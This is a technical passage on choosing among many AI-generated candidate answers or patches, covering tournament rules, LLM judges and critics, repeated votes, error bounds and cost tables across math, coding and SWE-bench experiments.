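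In one HMMT problem, the task is to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 in a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20. Both solutions correctly show that 7 must sit between 1 and 2. One fixes the position of 7 and counts 8 arrangements, while the other also counts the seven possible positions of 7 and gets the correct answer, 56. Four of the five judges picked the correct solution. The fifth, which compares how the solutions handle units, picked neither.

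Guan and Du tested whether the advantage comes from comparing pairs or from the list of aspects. One control kept the five aspects but had the judges approve or reject each solution separately. Another kept the tournament but replaced the aspects with five votes on which solution was better overall. All methods chose from the same eight candidates.

| Proposer and task | Majority vote | General comparison | Approval by aspect | Comparison by aspect |
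|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, AIME | 66.0% | 69.3% | 78.0% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.2, HMMT | 26.9% | 31.2% | 36.6% | 39.8% |
| GPT-5.2, Humanity's Last Exam | 12.0% | 11.0% | 12.7% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.2, legal chess moves | 52.7% | 61.7% | 62.0% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIME | 96.7% | 95.3% | 96.7% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HMMT | 50.5% | 49.5% | 50.5% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 48.0% | 43.3% | 46.3% | 49.7% |
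| Gemini 3.1 Pro, legal chess moves | 99.0% | 96.7% | 97.3% | 98.7% |

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult academic questions, here limited to multiple choice. Comparison by aspect beats approval by aspect in every row, although some of the differences are small. Guan and Du also tested choosing strong chess moves, a task with no single correct answer. With chess included, the 95% interval for the advantage of comparison excludes zero in seven of ten cases. The exceptions are both proposers on HMMT and Gemini on AIME.

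The general comparison does worse than approval by aspect in all eight rows, and with Gemini as the proposer it also does worse than a majority vote. Comparing two solutions is therefore not always better than judging them separately, and what the judge is asked can matter more than whether it compares. Guan and Du suggest that five answers to the same general question tend to repeat the same mistake, while judges that look at different aspects make different ones. Singh and colleagues got good results without aspects, perhaps because their prompt asks the judge to rate correctness and trace test cases instead of asking only which solution is better.

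When one solution was correct and the other wrong, the vote by aspect chose the correct one 78% to 92% of the time, depending on the task and the proposer, an edge over chance of roughly 0.28 to 0.42. For GPT-5.2 on legal chess moves, a single sample scored 57.3% and the oracle 80%. Comparison by aspect recovered 56% of that gap, and approval by aspect recovered 21%. Comparison used up to about four times as many input tokens as approval, because every call includes two solutions and every pair must be judged in both orders.

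## Turning comparisons into one choice

A comparator's results can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The selector therefore needs a tournament rule that specifies which pairs to compare and how to choose a winner from the results.

### Four rules on one pool

Suppose a pool holds four patches, A to D, and only A is correct. The comparator makes one mistake about A, and its verdicts on the wrong patches follow no clear order.

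| Pair | Winner |
|---|---|
| A and B | B |
| A and C | A |
| A and D | A |
| B and C | C |
| B and D | tie |
| C and D | D |

In a round robin, the selector compares all six pairs and submits the patch with the most wins. A patch's number of wins is called its Copeland score. Patch A has two wins and the others have one each, so the selector submits A despite the mistake.

Single elimination pairs the patches at random, drops the losers and repeats until one is left. If the number is odd, one patch advances without a match. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025) handles odd numbers the same way when grading answers. If A meets D first, A wins that match and then beats C in the final. In either of the other two draws, A eventually meets B and loses, assuming ties go to the earlier letter.

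The running-champion rule goes through the patches in order, compares each new one with the current champion, and keeps the winner. In the order A, B, C, D, each new patch wins, so the selector submits D. In the reverse order, D beats C and B but loses to A, so the selector submits A.

A Swiss system eliminates no patches and pairs those with similar records. If the first round compares A with B and C with D, and B and D win, the second round compares B with D and A with C. With four patches, a third round completes the round robin. With larger pools, a Swiss system can stop long before every pair has been compared.

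| Rule | Comparisons for k candidates | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | k(k − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 |
| Single elimination | k − 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Running champion | k − 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Swiss, three rounds | 3k/2 | 12 | 24 |

The rules also differ in waiting time. All 28 comparisons of a round robin can run at once, while elimination needs three rounds in sequence and a running champion needs seven.

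### A lone correct candidate

An elimination tournament is risky when only one of eight candidates is correct. If the comparator picks the correct candidate 75% of the time, that candidate wins all three of its matches with probability 0.75³, or 42%. With three votes per match, it wins each match 84% of the time and the tournament 60% of the time.

Keeping a running champion does worse, because a correct candidate that comes first must win seven matches, while one that comes last must win only one. Averaged over random orders, this method selects the correct candidate 34% of the time.

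In a round robin, a correct candidate can usually lose one match and still come first. If verdicts between wrong candidates are coin flips and ties are broken at random, a correct candidate that wins six of its seven matches comes first 89% of the time. Overall, the correct candidate comes first a little more than half the time, compared with 42% for elimination, but a round robin takes 28 comparisons instead of seven. Elimination with three votes per match takes 21 comparisons and does slightly better than the round robin. In this example, the weakness of elimination comes mostly from deciding each match by a single vote.

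### Why a Copeland winner must be correct

If the pool has at least one correct candidate and every correct candidate beats every wrong one, the candidate with the most wins in a round robin is always correct. With U wrong candidates in the pool, each correct candidate has at least U wins, while each wrong one can beat only the other wrong ones and so has at most U − 1.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues use this argument in their main selection theorem. They point out that comparisons within each group don't have to be accurate, which is useful because there is no right answer when both patches pass the hidden tests or both fail.

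Elimination and the running champion have the same guarantee, since under this condition only another correct candidate can knock out a correct one. The rules differ when the condition fails, as it often will. With four correct and four wrong candidates, the condition requires 16 verdicts to be right. With one correct candidate among the eight, it requires seven, and a comparator that is right 75% of the time gets all seven right only 13% of the time. The round robin still picks the correct candidate more than half the time with that comparator, so the condition is much stronger than necessary.

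### Guarantees for knockouts and leagues

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, prove that two kinds of tournament can get as close to certain success as desired on a given problem. Their knockout is single elimination with r votes per match. It needs two assumptions: the solve rate q is above zero, and the comparator picks the correct candidate with probability at least ½ + σ for every possible pair of a correct and a wrong candidate. Here σ is the worst case over all pairs for one problem, which is a much stricter requirement than a positive average edge over a benchmark. The probability of failure is then at most

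(1 − q)^k + ⌈log₂ k⌉ × e^(−2rσ²)

The first term is the chance that the pool has no correct candidate. The second term comes from tracking one correct candidate through the tournament. It has at most log₂ k matches to win (rounded up), and the exponential bounds its chance of losing each one. If it loses to another correct candidate, the proof tracks that one instead. The probability of failure falls exponentially as k and r grow together, but the bound is loose. With eight candidates and σ = 0.25, the second term exceeds 1 for any r below nine, so the bound is uninformative.

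Another of their theorems keeps the number of votes fixed and increases only the number of candidates. Let p be the share of correct candidates in one round, and P the probability that a correct candidate wins a match against a wrong one. A winner is correct if both candidates were correct, or if one was and it won, so the share in the next round is

p² + 2p(1 − p)P

This is larger than p whenever P is above one half and p is between 0 and 1. The table compares the formula's result at q = 0.3 and P = 0.75 with that of the lenient critic from the earlier example, which accepts 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones.

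| Candidates | Knockout | Lenient critic | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.5% | 57.9% | 76.0% |
| 8 | 65.0% | 64.9% | 94.2% |
| 16 | 76.4% | 65.8% | 99.7% |
| 64 | 91.6% | 65.9% | 100% |

The critic does better at small k but soon reaches its precision ceiling. The knockout keeps improving because each doubling of the pool adds a round of matches, and each round raises the share of correct candidates. Once most candidates are correct, each doubling cuts the failure rate nearly in half, so the failure rate follows a power law in k.

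All of this depends on the comparator being better than chance against every wrong candidate. If one common mistake persuades it more than half the time, a larger pool makes that mistake more likely to win, much as with majority voting. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is restrictive, and their league algorithm relaxes it. Each candidate plays M randomly chosen opponents, and the one with the highest average win rate wins. The comparator may now be systematically wrong about some pairs. Instead, the proposer must have some probability c of producing a correct candidate whose average win rate, against a random candidate from the proposer, is at least Δ higher than that of any wrong candidate. Failure then has probability at most

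(1 − c)^k + 2k × e^(−MΔ²/8) + 2k × e^(−(k − 1)Δ²/8)

The last two terms cover errors in the estimated win rates caused by too few matches or an unrepresentative pool. This bound also falls exponentially, but slowly. With Δ = 0.2, the last term stays above 1 until the pool has about 1,600 candidates, far more than the 64 in the largest experiments.

Neither assumption implies the other. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the proposer outputs a correct answer A 20% of the time, a wrong answer B 20% of the time, and a wrong answer C 60% of the time. A beats both B and C in 60% of comparisons, but B beats C in 90%. B has an average win rate of 72% and A only 58%, so a league picks B. A knockout with enough votes per match picks A. A Copeland count with enough votes per pair would also pick A, because it counts a 60% preference and a 90% preference each as one win.

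In another example with the same three answers, A loses to B 60% of the time but beats C 90% of the time, while B and C are evenly matched. A wins a league because its average win rate is 65%, compared with 55% for B. In a knockout with many votes per match, A almost certainly loses if it meets B.

In practice the two algorithms performed about equally. On GPQA, the knockout raised accuracy from 45% with one candidate to 55% with 64, with candidates and votes split between two open models of about 70 billion parameters each. With eight candidates and four votes per match, which takes at most 40 model calls, it beat a majority vote over 64 answers. In the league, four or five opponents per candidate were enough to match the accuracy of a full round robin among 16 candidates.

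Accuracy levels off well below 100% because many problems violate the assumptions. Chen and colleagues estimated the comparator's accuracy on each problem, kept the problems where this was above one half and the candidates included both right and wrong answers, and reran the knockout. Accuracy on these problems rose from 55% to 80% as the pool of candidates grew. It still levelled off, probably because an estimate above one half doesn't ensure the comparator beats chance on every pair.

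### Spending comparisons on near-equals

A round robin spends many comparisons on candidates that have already lost several times. Singh and colleagues avoid this with a two-stage algorithm.

In the coverage stage, every candidate meets at least two different opponents, so one unlucky verdict can't decide its rank. The first pairs are random. After that, a candidate that needs another opponent gets the available one with the closest score. In the Swiss stage, the algorithm sorts the candidates by score and, starting at the top, pairs each with the closest-scoring candidate among the next eight places. If several are equally close, it chooses one the candidate has not yet met. It then updates the scores, sorts again and continues until it has used up its comparisons.

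The difference between the comparator's two ratings, each from 1 to 10, determines how much the result counts:

weight = max(|rating A − rating B| / 9, 0.1)

A candidate's score is its weighted win rate, with a tie counting as half a win. For example, a candidate that wins one match 9 to 3 and loses another 6 to 7 has weights of 0.67 and 0.11 for those matches, so its score is 0.86. Its unweighted win rate would be 0.5. Weighting helps if large margins are more reliable than small ones, but it also makes wrong judgments with large margins count for more.

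On 131 LiveCodeBench problems with 16 candidates each, the algorithm reached 76.3% and random pairing reached 72.5%, both with 48 comparisons per problem. The difference is only five problems, so it is weak evidence for the pairing strategy. Singh and colleagues found larger gains from pairwise comparison over a single sample. On the hardest problems, 48 comparisons raised accuracy from 40.2% to 63.9%. On the easy ones, a single sample was already right 99.3% of the time.

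They match near-equals because, under the Bradley–Terry model, a match between closely ranked candidates is the most informative. That is true for ranking a whole pool, but a selector needs only one correct candidate, so comparing the two leading programs again is a waste if both are correct.

Extra comparisons between leading candidates may also add noise. Sandan and colleagues measured how well language-model scores agreed with human scores for candidates that lost in the first round of a knockout and for those that lasted longer. On university exam answers, the correlation was 0.48 for the first group and 0.56 for the second. On machine translations, it fell from 0.23 to 0.15. Some of that fall may be because the surviving translations were closer in quality, which lowers any scorer's correlation.

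### Choosing from 5,000 programs

*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to write 5,000 programs for each of the 39 subtasks in the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. A full round robin among the 5,000 programs for one subtask would take about 12.5 million comparisons.

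To shrink the pool, the system grouped programs that gave identical outputs on 100 generated test inputs, much as AlphaCode did. The model also wrote a set of checking programs, and the system kept an input only if at least 75% of them accepted it. The system used the program with the longest reasoning to represent each group.

The system then compared each representative with ten randomly chosen others, in a partial round robin, and ranked the groups by wins. To limit position bias, it put each program first in about half of its comparisons. It submitted programs from the top-ranked groups, within the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem.

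It scored 446.75 out of 600, enough for a gold medal. The best silver medallist scored 436.72. Samadi and colleagues also tried other ways of ranking the same programs:

| Ranking method | Score |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning first, no groups | 277.36 |
| Largest group first | 299.87 |
| Random programs, no groups | 300.10 |
| Groups whose outputs agree most with all programs | 314.22 |
| Tournament by wins, random representatives | 406.49 |
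| Tournament by average rating | 441.11 |
| Tournament by wins | 446.75 |

Ranking by group size did no better than random choice, because on problems this hard the correct programs are often a small minority. The tournament added more than 130 points to the best method based on agreement. Counting wins worked about as well as averaging the judge's ratings, but choosing each group's representative at random lowered the score by about 40 points, even though the programs in a group had behaved identically on all 100 inputs.

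Playing ten matches per group was much better than playing one, but more than ten added little. The tournament still used about 7.3 billion tokens, as many as it took to write the programs. The task is also easier than picking a single candidate because, with 50 submissions, the best program's group only has to rank in the top 50 rather than first. It ranked in the top 50 in 35 of the 39 subtasks.

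### Rules and gates on the GPT-5.4 nano pool

Sunkaraneni and colleagues compared several rules on the same saved patches, with five comparator votes per pair.

| Selector | Solved | Tasks out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Single elimination | 74.6% | 373 |
| Running champion | 75.6% | 378 |
| Round robin (Copeland) | 75.8% | 379 |
| Round robin after a unanimous critic gate | 76.0% | 380 |
| Round robin after a light critic gate | 76.4% | 382 |

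The light gate is the lenient one from the headline experiment, and the unanimous gate requires a yes from all five critic calls. Their results differ by only two tasks, and both did slightly better than no gate.

The gap between elimination and the round robin is larger, at six tasks, but still small compared with the differences between pools. On the two Qwen pools, changing how the tournament counted votes and ties changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. With the same rule, recovery ranged from 27% to 69% across the four proposers. Improving the comparator is therefore likely to help more than improving the tournament.

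### What the comparisons cost

Sunkaraneni and colleagues also estimated the cost of each selector from its token use. The costs include $0.90 for generating the eight patches. The accuracies are the averages over repeated selections described earlier.

| Selector | Comparator calls per task | Cost per task | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 0 | $0.90 | 68.4% |
| Round robin among three patches, three votes | 9 | $0.92 | 72.5% |
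| Round robin among four patches, three votes | 17 | $0.95 | 73.9% |
| Single elimination, three votes | 20 | $0.95 | 75.2% |
| Round robin, one vote | 26 | $0.97 | 75.5% |
| Round robin, three votes | 78 | $1.10 | 76.2% |

Elimination with three votes and a round robin with one vote use similar numbers of calls and reach nearly the same accuracy, as in the example with a lone correct candidate. The number of comparisons seems to matter more than how the selector arranges them.

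The first vote per pair solves the most extra tasks per dollar. Over 500 tasks, it costs about $35 more than picking a patch at random and solves about 35 more tasks, or $1 for each. Going from one vote to three costs another $68 and solves three or four more, at about $20 each. Adding five critic calls per patch raises the cost to $1.25 per task and accuracy to 76.4%, at an even higher cost per extra task solved. These costs per extra task assume that the eight patches already exist. Most of the added expense over a single run, which costs about $0.11 per task, comes from generating the pool.

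With five critic votes and three comparator votes, judging uses 2.8% of the tokens on SWE-bench Verified but accounts for about 28% of the cost. The likely reason is that an agent resends its growing history to the model at every step, so nearly all of the 15.5 million tokens used for generation on each task are input. Providers usually charge less for input than for output, especially when the input repeats earlier text. The judges produce about 40% of the output tokens.

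On MATH, generating eight solutions to one problem takes about 7,000 tokens, and judging them takes about 331,000, or 98% of the total. That is enough to generate nearly 400 more solutions. The judges beat a majority vote over eight answers by 71.2% to 58.6%, but they used far more tokens to do it. On SWE-bench Verified, judging takes fewer tokens than one more run of the agent.

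## When repeating a judgment helps

Comparator votes on SWE-bench are cheap enough that a selector could collect many more of them. In theory, enough votes can make even a poor comparator reliable. If a comparator picks the correct candidate of a pair 60% of the time and its votes are independent, a majority of three votes is right 65% of the time, a majority of 25 is right 85%, and a majority of 101 is right 98%.

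Sunkaraneni and colleagues extend this idea to a whole pool in an amplification theorem. They assume that the pool contains a correct candidate, that the comparator prefers the correct candidate with probability at least ½ + σ in every pair of one correct and one wrong candidate, and that repeated votes on the same pair are independent. Before the comparator votes, a critic may examine each candidate m times, and a single rejection removes the candidate. This critic never rejects a correct candidate, and each call rejects a wrong one with probability at least β.

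To derive the bound, take one correct candidate and one wrong one. The wrong candidate survives all m critic calls with probability at most (1 − β)^m. If it survives, the correct candidate fails to win a majority of r votes with probability at most e^(−2rσ²). This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value. The pair causes trouble only if both things happen, so the two probabilities multiply. A pool of k candidates has fewer than k² such pairs, and the chance that at least one causes trouble is at most the sum of their separate chances:

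selection error ≤ k² × (1 − β)^m × e^(−2rσ²)

If every correct candidate beats every surviving wrong one, the Copeland argument given earlier guarantees a correct winner. The chance that the pool has no correct candidate adds to the chance that one of these comparisons fails.

### How many votes the bound requires

With eight candidates and no critic, a selection error of at most 5% requires 64e^(−2rσ²) ≤ 0.05, or r ≥ 3.58/σ². Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured the table's edge of 0.40 on MATH and its edge of 0.04 when Qwen-27B compared patches from its own pool.

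| Edge | Accuracy of one vote | Votes per pair, from the bound | Votes per pair, sharper calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 90% | 23 | 7 |
| 0.10 | 60% | about 360 | about 180 |
| 0.04 | 54% | over 2,200 | about 1,160 |

The bound is conservative. It allows for 64 correct-wrong pairs, but a pool of eight has at most 16, which occurs when half the candidates are correct. Hoeffding's inequality also overstates the chance that a majority is wrong. The last column uses 16 pairs and the binomial distribution instead. Even that column overstates what a selector needs, because a correct candidate can lose a match in a round robin and still come first. For eight candidates, the knockout bound of Chen and colleagues has a factor of 3 instead of 64.

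None of these refinements changes how the number of votes depends on the edge, σ. Halving σ quadruples the number of votes per pair, while doubling the pool from eight to 16 candidates raises it by only about a fifth. At an edge of 0.04, the bound is more than 60,000 votes per task across the 28 pairs in a pool of eight.

### Samples that carry no information

More samples make the pool more likely to contain a correct candidate, but they don't necessarily help anyone recognize it. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with an artificial problem in which 99 of 100 possible answers are correct and the proposer draws each answer with equal probability, regardless of which one is wrong.

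A comparator choosing between answers 7 and 12 has a positive edge only if it chooses 12 more than half the time when 7 is wrong and less than half the time when 12 is wrong. But it has the same information in both cases, so it chooses 12 with the same probability, which can't be both above and below one half. Even millions of extra samples don't help, because they look the same whichever answer is wrong. Similarly, any answer might be correct, so a critic that never rejects a correct answer can't reject anything.

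A random pick is right 99% of the time here, so the selector's lack of information does little harm. It does much more harm if only one of the 100 answers is correct. The oracle is still nearly perfect, because 500 samples contain the correct answer with probability above 99%, but a selector with no other information is right only 1% of the time.

The construction is designed so that an answer's frequency is not evidence of its correctness. On real problems, correct answers often recur, which is why majority voting works. Where frequency doesn't help, the selector needs other evidence, such as the result of running a program. Suppose every correct program passes a check and each wrong one fails it 20% of the time. Given one correct and one wrong program, choosing the one that passes and breaking ties at random gives an edge of 0.1 over chance.

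Repeating such a check helps when each run uses a new input. If a wrong program fails on 20% of random inputs, it has only about a 1% chance of passing 20 new ones. Running the same input 20 times adds little, because a program that passed once will normally pass again.

### What extra critic calls cost

The theorem assumes that the critic never rejects a correct candidate. Real critics sometimes do, which adds at most m × γ to the error, where γ = 1 − t is the probability that one call rejects a correct candidate.

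On MATH, the critic rejected 69% of wrong answers and 6% of correct ones. With 23 comparator votes and an edge of 0.40, the bound is 4.1% without a critic. A single critic call reduces this 4.1% to 1.3% but adds 6 percentage points for rejected correct answers, so the bound rises to 7.3%. A critic is more useful when there are few comparator votes, because there are more errors for it to remove.

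The extra term is also a worst case because it tracks only one correct candidate. If the calls are independent, five calls remove a lone correct candidate 27% of the time, but when a pool has four correct candidates, they remove all four only 0.5% of the time. Repeated rejection is therefore riskiest on the hard problems where correct candidates are rare.

Repetition also can't help if the critic's rejections contain no information about correctness. When Qwen-27B judged software patches, it rejected 6% of the correct ones and 4% of the wrong ones. Filtering with it repeatedly would mostly shrink the pool, and would remove correct patches slightly faster than wrong ones.

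### A positive edge on average

The theorem requires an edge on every correct-wrong pair, but experiments usually report an average over pairs. Suppose two comparators are each right 54% of the time. The first has a 54% chance of being right on each pair, while the second is always right on 54% of pairs and always wrong on the rest. With a few thousand votes per pair, the first becomes almost perfect, but the second is still right on only 54%. One vote per pair can't distinguish them, because both have a measured edge of 0.04.

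Real judges are a mixture of the two. *The Coin Flip Judge?* repeated the same comparison 50 times on each of 29 questions, using two small OpenAI models and varying the order of the answers. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten. On other questions, the verdicts were close to a coin flip. On average, 11 votes were enough for the majority to match the 50-vote verdict with 95% probability.

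Matching the 50-vote verdict shows that a judgment is stable, not that it is correct. The two models' majority verdicts disagreed on about a quarter of the questions. If one answer is better on those questions, at least one model's majority verdict is wrong, and adding votes only makes that wrong verdict more stable.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found a similar limit in comparisons of whole AI systems, using 23 pairs for which human votes settled on a winner. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the human winner on 22 of the pairs after 25 verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach stable agreement on eight pairs at any number of verdicts tested, and GPT-6 Luna did not on 16. On those pairs, the judge's win rate either favored the wrong system or was too close to one half to give a stable result. Human preference is a different standard from passing a hidden test, but the statistical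 problem is the same.

### Votes that repeat the same mistake

Repeated calls to one model are independent once the pair and the prompt are fixed, because each call draws its own random tokens. But if the model chooses the wrong candidate 95% of the time on one pair and the right one 95% of the time on another, its errors will cluster on the first pair. Across a benchmark, this clustering appears as correlation between votes. The underlying problem is that some pairs have a negative edge, meaning that the model is more likely to choose the wrong candidate than the right one.

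A standard formula converts the correlation into an effective number of votes. If the errors of n votes have an average correlation ρ, their average is about as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 even unlimited votes are worth only two.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured the correlation between repeated votes from one model on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the correlation between votes from different models on RewardBench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers.

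| Votes | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Five from one Qwen3 model | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.0 |
| Five from one MiniMax model | 0.66 to 0.71 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| One each from nine models of seven families | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| One each from ten open-weight models | 0.21 | 3.5 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of the LLMBar pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The same model recovered 85% of the oracle gap as a judge on MATH, so its failure here comes from the task as much as from the model. Yang and colleagues also tried to predict the accuracy of majority votes from single votes. On LLMBar, their predictions were typically off by 7.8 points when they assumed the votes were independent, and by 0.8 points when they allowed for the correlation between votes.

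Using different models helps, but less than the number of models suggests. In Kohli's panel, the most correlated pair came from different companies, Anthropic and Google. On a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, rewording the prompt and raising the temperature barely changed the correlation, and asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it. When all nine models agreed on that task, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. On RewardBench, the best single judge scored 95.5% and the panel's majority scored 92.7%, although a user needs labelled examples to know which judge is best.

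### When a majority lowers the ceiling

Critics have the same problem, and repeating their judgments can lower accuracy as well as waste calls. Iyengar models this by giving each candidate its own acceptance probability. A majority vote over many calls almost always accepts candidates whose probability is above one half and rejects those below it. Repetition therefore helps when most wrong candidates are below one half, but it makes a wrong candidate that the critic usually accepts even more likely to pass.

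Let t₁ and f₁ be the critic's true and false acceptance rates with one call, and t_m and f_m the rates for a majority of m calls, with m odd. On a given problem, the precision ceiling rises and falls with the critic's ratio t/f, so m calls give a lower ceiling than one call exactly when

f_m / f₁ > t_m / t₁

In words, the majority must increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. An increase in false acceptances alone is not enough.

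In one of Iyengar's examples, a critic has a 0.75 probability per call of accepting each candidate in a group that makes up 60% of the wrong candidates, and a 0.05 probability for each of the rest. One call accepts 47% of wrong candidates on average, while a majority vote over many calls accepts 60%. If the critic always accepts 90% of correct candidates and never accepts the other 10%, repetition doesn't change how many correct candidates it accepts. At a solve rate of 0.4, repetition then lowers the ceiling from 56% to 50%.

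If the critic instead accepts every correct candidate with probability 0.6 per call, taking a majority vote over many calls accepts nearly all of them. The ceiling then rises from 46% to 53%, even though false acceptances increase by the same amount as before.

Both patterns occur among the eight language-model judges mentioned earlier. Iyengar treated each call as a verdict from a randomly chosen judge. The table compares the majority verdict from nine calls with the verdict from a single call.

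| Effect of nine calls | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | multiplied by 1.05 | multiplied by 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | multiplied by 1.03 | multiplied by 1.07 |
| Average ceiling | stays near 72% | rises from 57% to 64% |
| Change in success, in points | −0.3 to +0.1 | +1.2 to +4.8 |

On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. A majority vote makes these answers more likely to pass and lowers the ceiling on 61% of the questions, but on GPQA it raises the ceiling on 86% of the questions. The gain on GPQA grew with the number of candidates, from 1.2 points with four to 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct answer, so success depends more on the share of accepted answers that are correct.

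Average acceptance rates predict this gain poorly. Iyengar's model, using the same average rates for every question, predicted gains of 3.7, 7.3 and 10.0 points on GPQA. These were at least twice the actual gains, because the judges' error rates vary with the difficulty of the question. The model's predictions were within 0.2 points of the actual gains when it instead used the judges' verdicts on each question in a small labelled sample.

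Even on GPQA, the best use of a fixed budget was usually more than one judge call but fewer than nine. If a judge call uses as much of the budget as generating an answer, always using nine calls scored 3.8 points below the best allocation on average, and always using one call scored 2.6 points below it. A sample of questions with known answers was enough to find the best policy.

### Fifteen votes on the nano pool

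On the GPT-5.4 nano patches, the round robin stopped improving after three votes per pair. Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured a solve rate of 76.2% with three or five votes and 75.9% with fifteen. That drop is less than two tasks out of 500, too small to show that extra votes do harm. But going from three votes to fifteen took almost 300 more comparator calls per task without raising the solve rate.

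If the votes had been independent and each more likely to be right than wrong on every pair, adding votes should have improved the results somewhat. On a pair where one vote is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of fifteen 79%. With three votes, the selector failed to choose a passing patch on about 14 tasks whose pools contained one. If each vote had been slightly more likely to favour the correct patch on most of these tasks, fifteen votes should have recovered several of them.

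More likely, the comparator consistently prefers a wrong patch or declares a tie on most of these tasks. The faulty tests described earlier may be to blame on some of them. The first few votes removed most of the random error, leaving errors that the comparator makes every time.

### Choosing at every step

A selector can also choose during the work instead of waiting for complete answers. An agent repairing a bug might propose eight edits, apply the one the selector picks, and then propose eight more. A good choice keeps a correct final patch within reach and brings it closer. Suppose a task takes at most L good choices, and each choice fails with probability at most ε, whatever happened before it. The whole attempt can fail only if at least one choice fails, so

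total failure ≤ L × ε

The steps don't have to be independent. An early choice can change all the later steps, as long as the error rate stays below ε in every situation the agent reaches.

With 20 steps, a 5% limit on total failure requires an error of at most 0.25% at each step. At an edge of 0.1 with eight candidates, the bound then requires about 510 votes per pair instead of 360. This number grows only logarithmically as the error target shrinks, but the selector now has to run 20 tournaments, so the total number of votes is about 28 times larger. Generation failures also accumulate across steps, so a 1% chance at each step that none of the proposed edits is useful can add up to 20 percentage points of failure over the whole task.

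The bound treats every mistake as fatal, so it is pessimistic for an agent that can notice and undo a bad edit. However, it also assumes that the judge has an edge on unfinished work, which may be much harder to judge than a complete answer. Sunkaraneni and colleagues illustrate this with logic circuits, where the task is to find inputs that make the output true. Checking a complete set of inputs is easy, but deciding whether a solution still exists after setting the first input to false can be as hard as solving a whole new circuit.

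The experiments do little to test this part of the theory. As the team acknowledges, they mostly measure one final choice among complete patches, solutions or proofs. They therefore don't establish how large the comparator's edge is on intermediate steps or how quickly errors build up over a long task.

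## What the selector knows

Repeating a judgment gives the selector no new evidence. Researchers can measure how much evidence matters by keeping the pool of candidates fixed and changing only the information given to the selector.

In software repair, the evidence a selector lacks is mostly code. A patch contains only the changed lines and a few lines around them. The critic's prompt in the GPT-5.4 nano experiment requires it to trace the failure from the bug report to the code that causes it, then state what the patched code does with the smallest failing input. For `kernS`, the critic needs the rest of the function to do this.

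### Letting the judge read the repository

Sunkaraneni and colleagues had Qwen-27B compare patches from its own saved pool, first with only the bug report and the patches, then with context from the repository added. The pool and its oracle score of 79.2% were the same in both cases.

| | Patches only | With repository context |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 32% | 33% |
| Accuracy on decided pairs | 56% | 63% |
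| Comparator edge | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Tasks solved | 67.0% | 69.6% |
| Recovery, as published | 24% | 40% |

The comparator improved because it chose the right patch more often when it didn't tie. It tied as often as before, and its verdicts were just as sensitive to patch order. Going from 0.04 to 0.09 cuts the number of votes needed about fivefold, according to the bound on repeated votes.

The end result is less impressive, because a gain of 2.6 points is only 13 tasks out of 500. That would be statistically significant only if fewer than about 40 tasks changed outcome in either direction. The published recovery figures also imply a baseline of about 63%, below the 66.4% the team reports elsewhere for the average patch in this pool. With 66.4% as the baseline, recovery is 5% without the repository and 25% with it. Always submitting the first patch would have solved 68.6% of tasks, which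 is more than the comparator solved without the repository and only one point less than it solved with it.

Other changes to the selector can matter as much as repository access. In the comparison of four proposers, the common selector reached 72.3% on Qwen-27B's patches without reading the repository. Repository context also makes each judgment much slower. The repository experiment is still good evidence that information affects selection, because the candidates stayed the same, but it doesn't show that repository access is enough to make a weak comparator good.

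### Fixes and harms

The counts of fixes and harms that Hu used on GPQA also give a simple way to compare different kinds of evidence. A selector can gain only on recoverable problems, where the first answer is wrong but another is right, and it can lose only where the first answer is right:

gain = (recoverable share × capture rate) − (correct share × harm rate)

The capture rate is the fraction of recoverable problems that the selector fixes. The harm rate is the fraction of correct first answers that it replaces with wrong ones. When the evidence for a problem is missing, the selector keeps the first answer, which lowers both rates.

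Hu tested several selectors on LiveCodeBench. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote five programs per problem with three random seeds, producing 2,888 pools. The first program was correct in 2,089 pools, and another 339 pools were recoverable.

| What chooses the program | Correct | Fixed | Harmed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first program | 72.3% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Smaller model from another family, reading the code | 74.3% | 175 | 118 | 17% |
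| Tests written by a model | 75.0% | 80 | 2 | 23% |
| Model from the proposer's family, reading the code | 75.8% | 199 | 98 | 30% |
| Public tests | 80.5% | 235 | 0 | 69% |
| Oracle | 84.1% | 339 | 0 | 100% |

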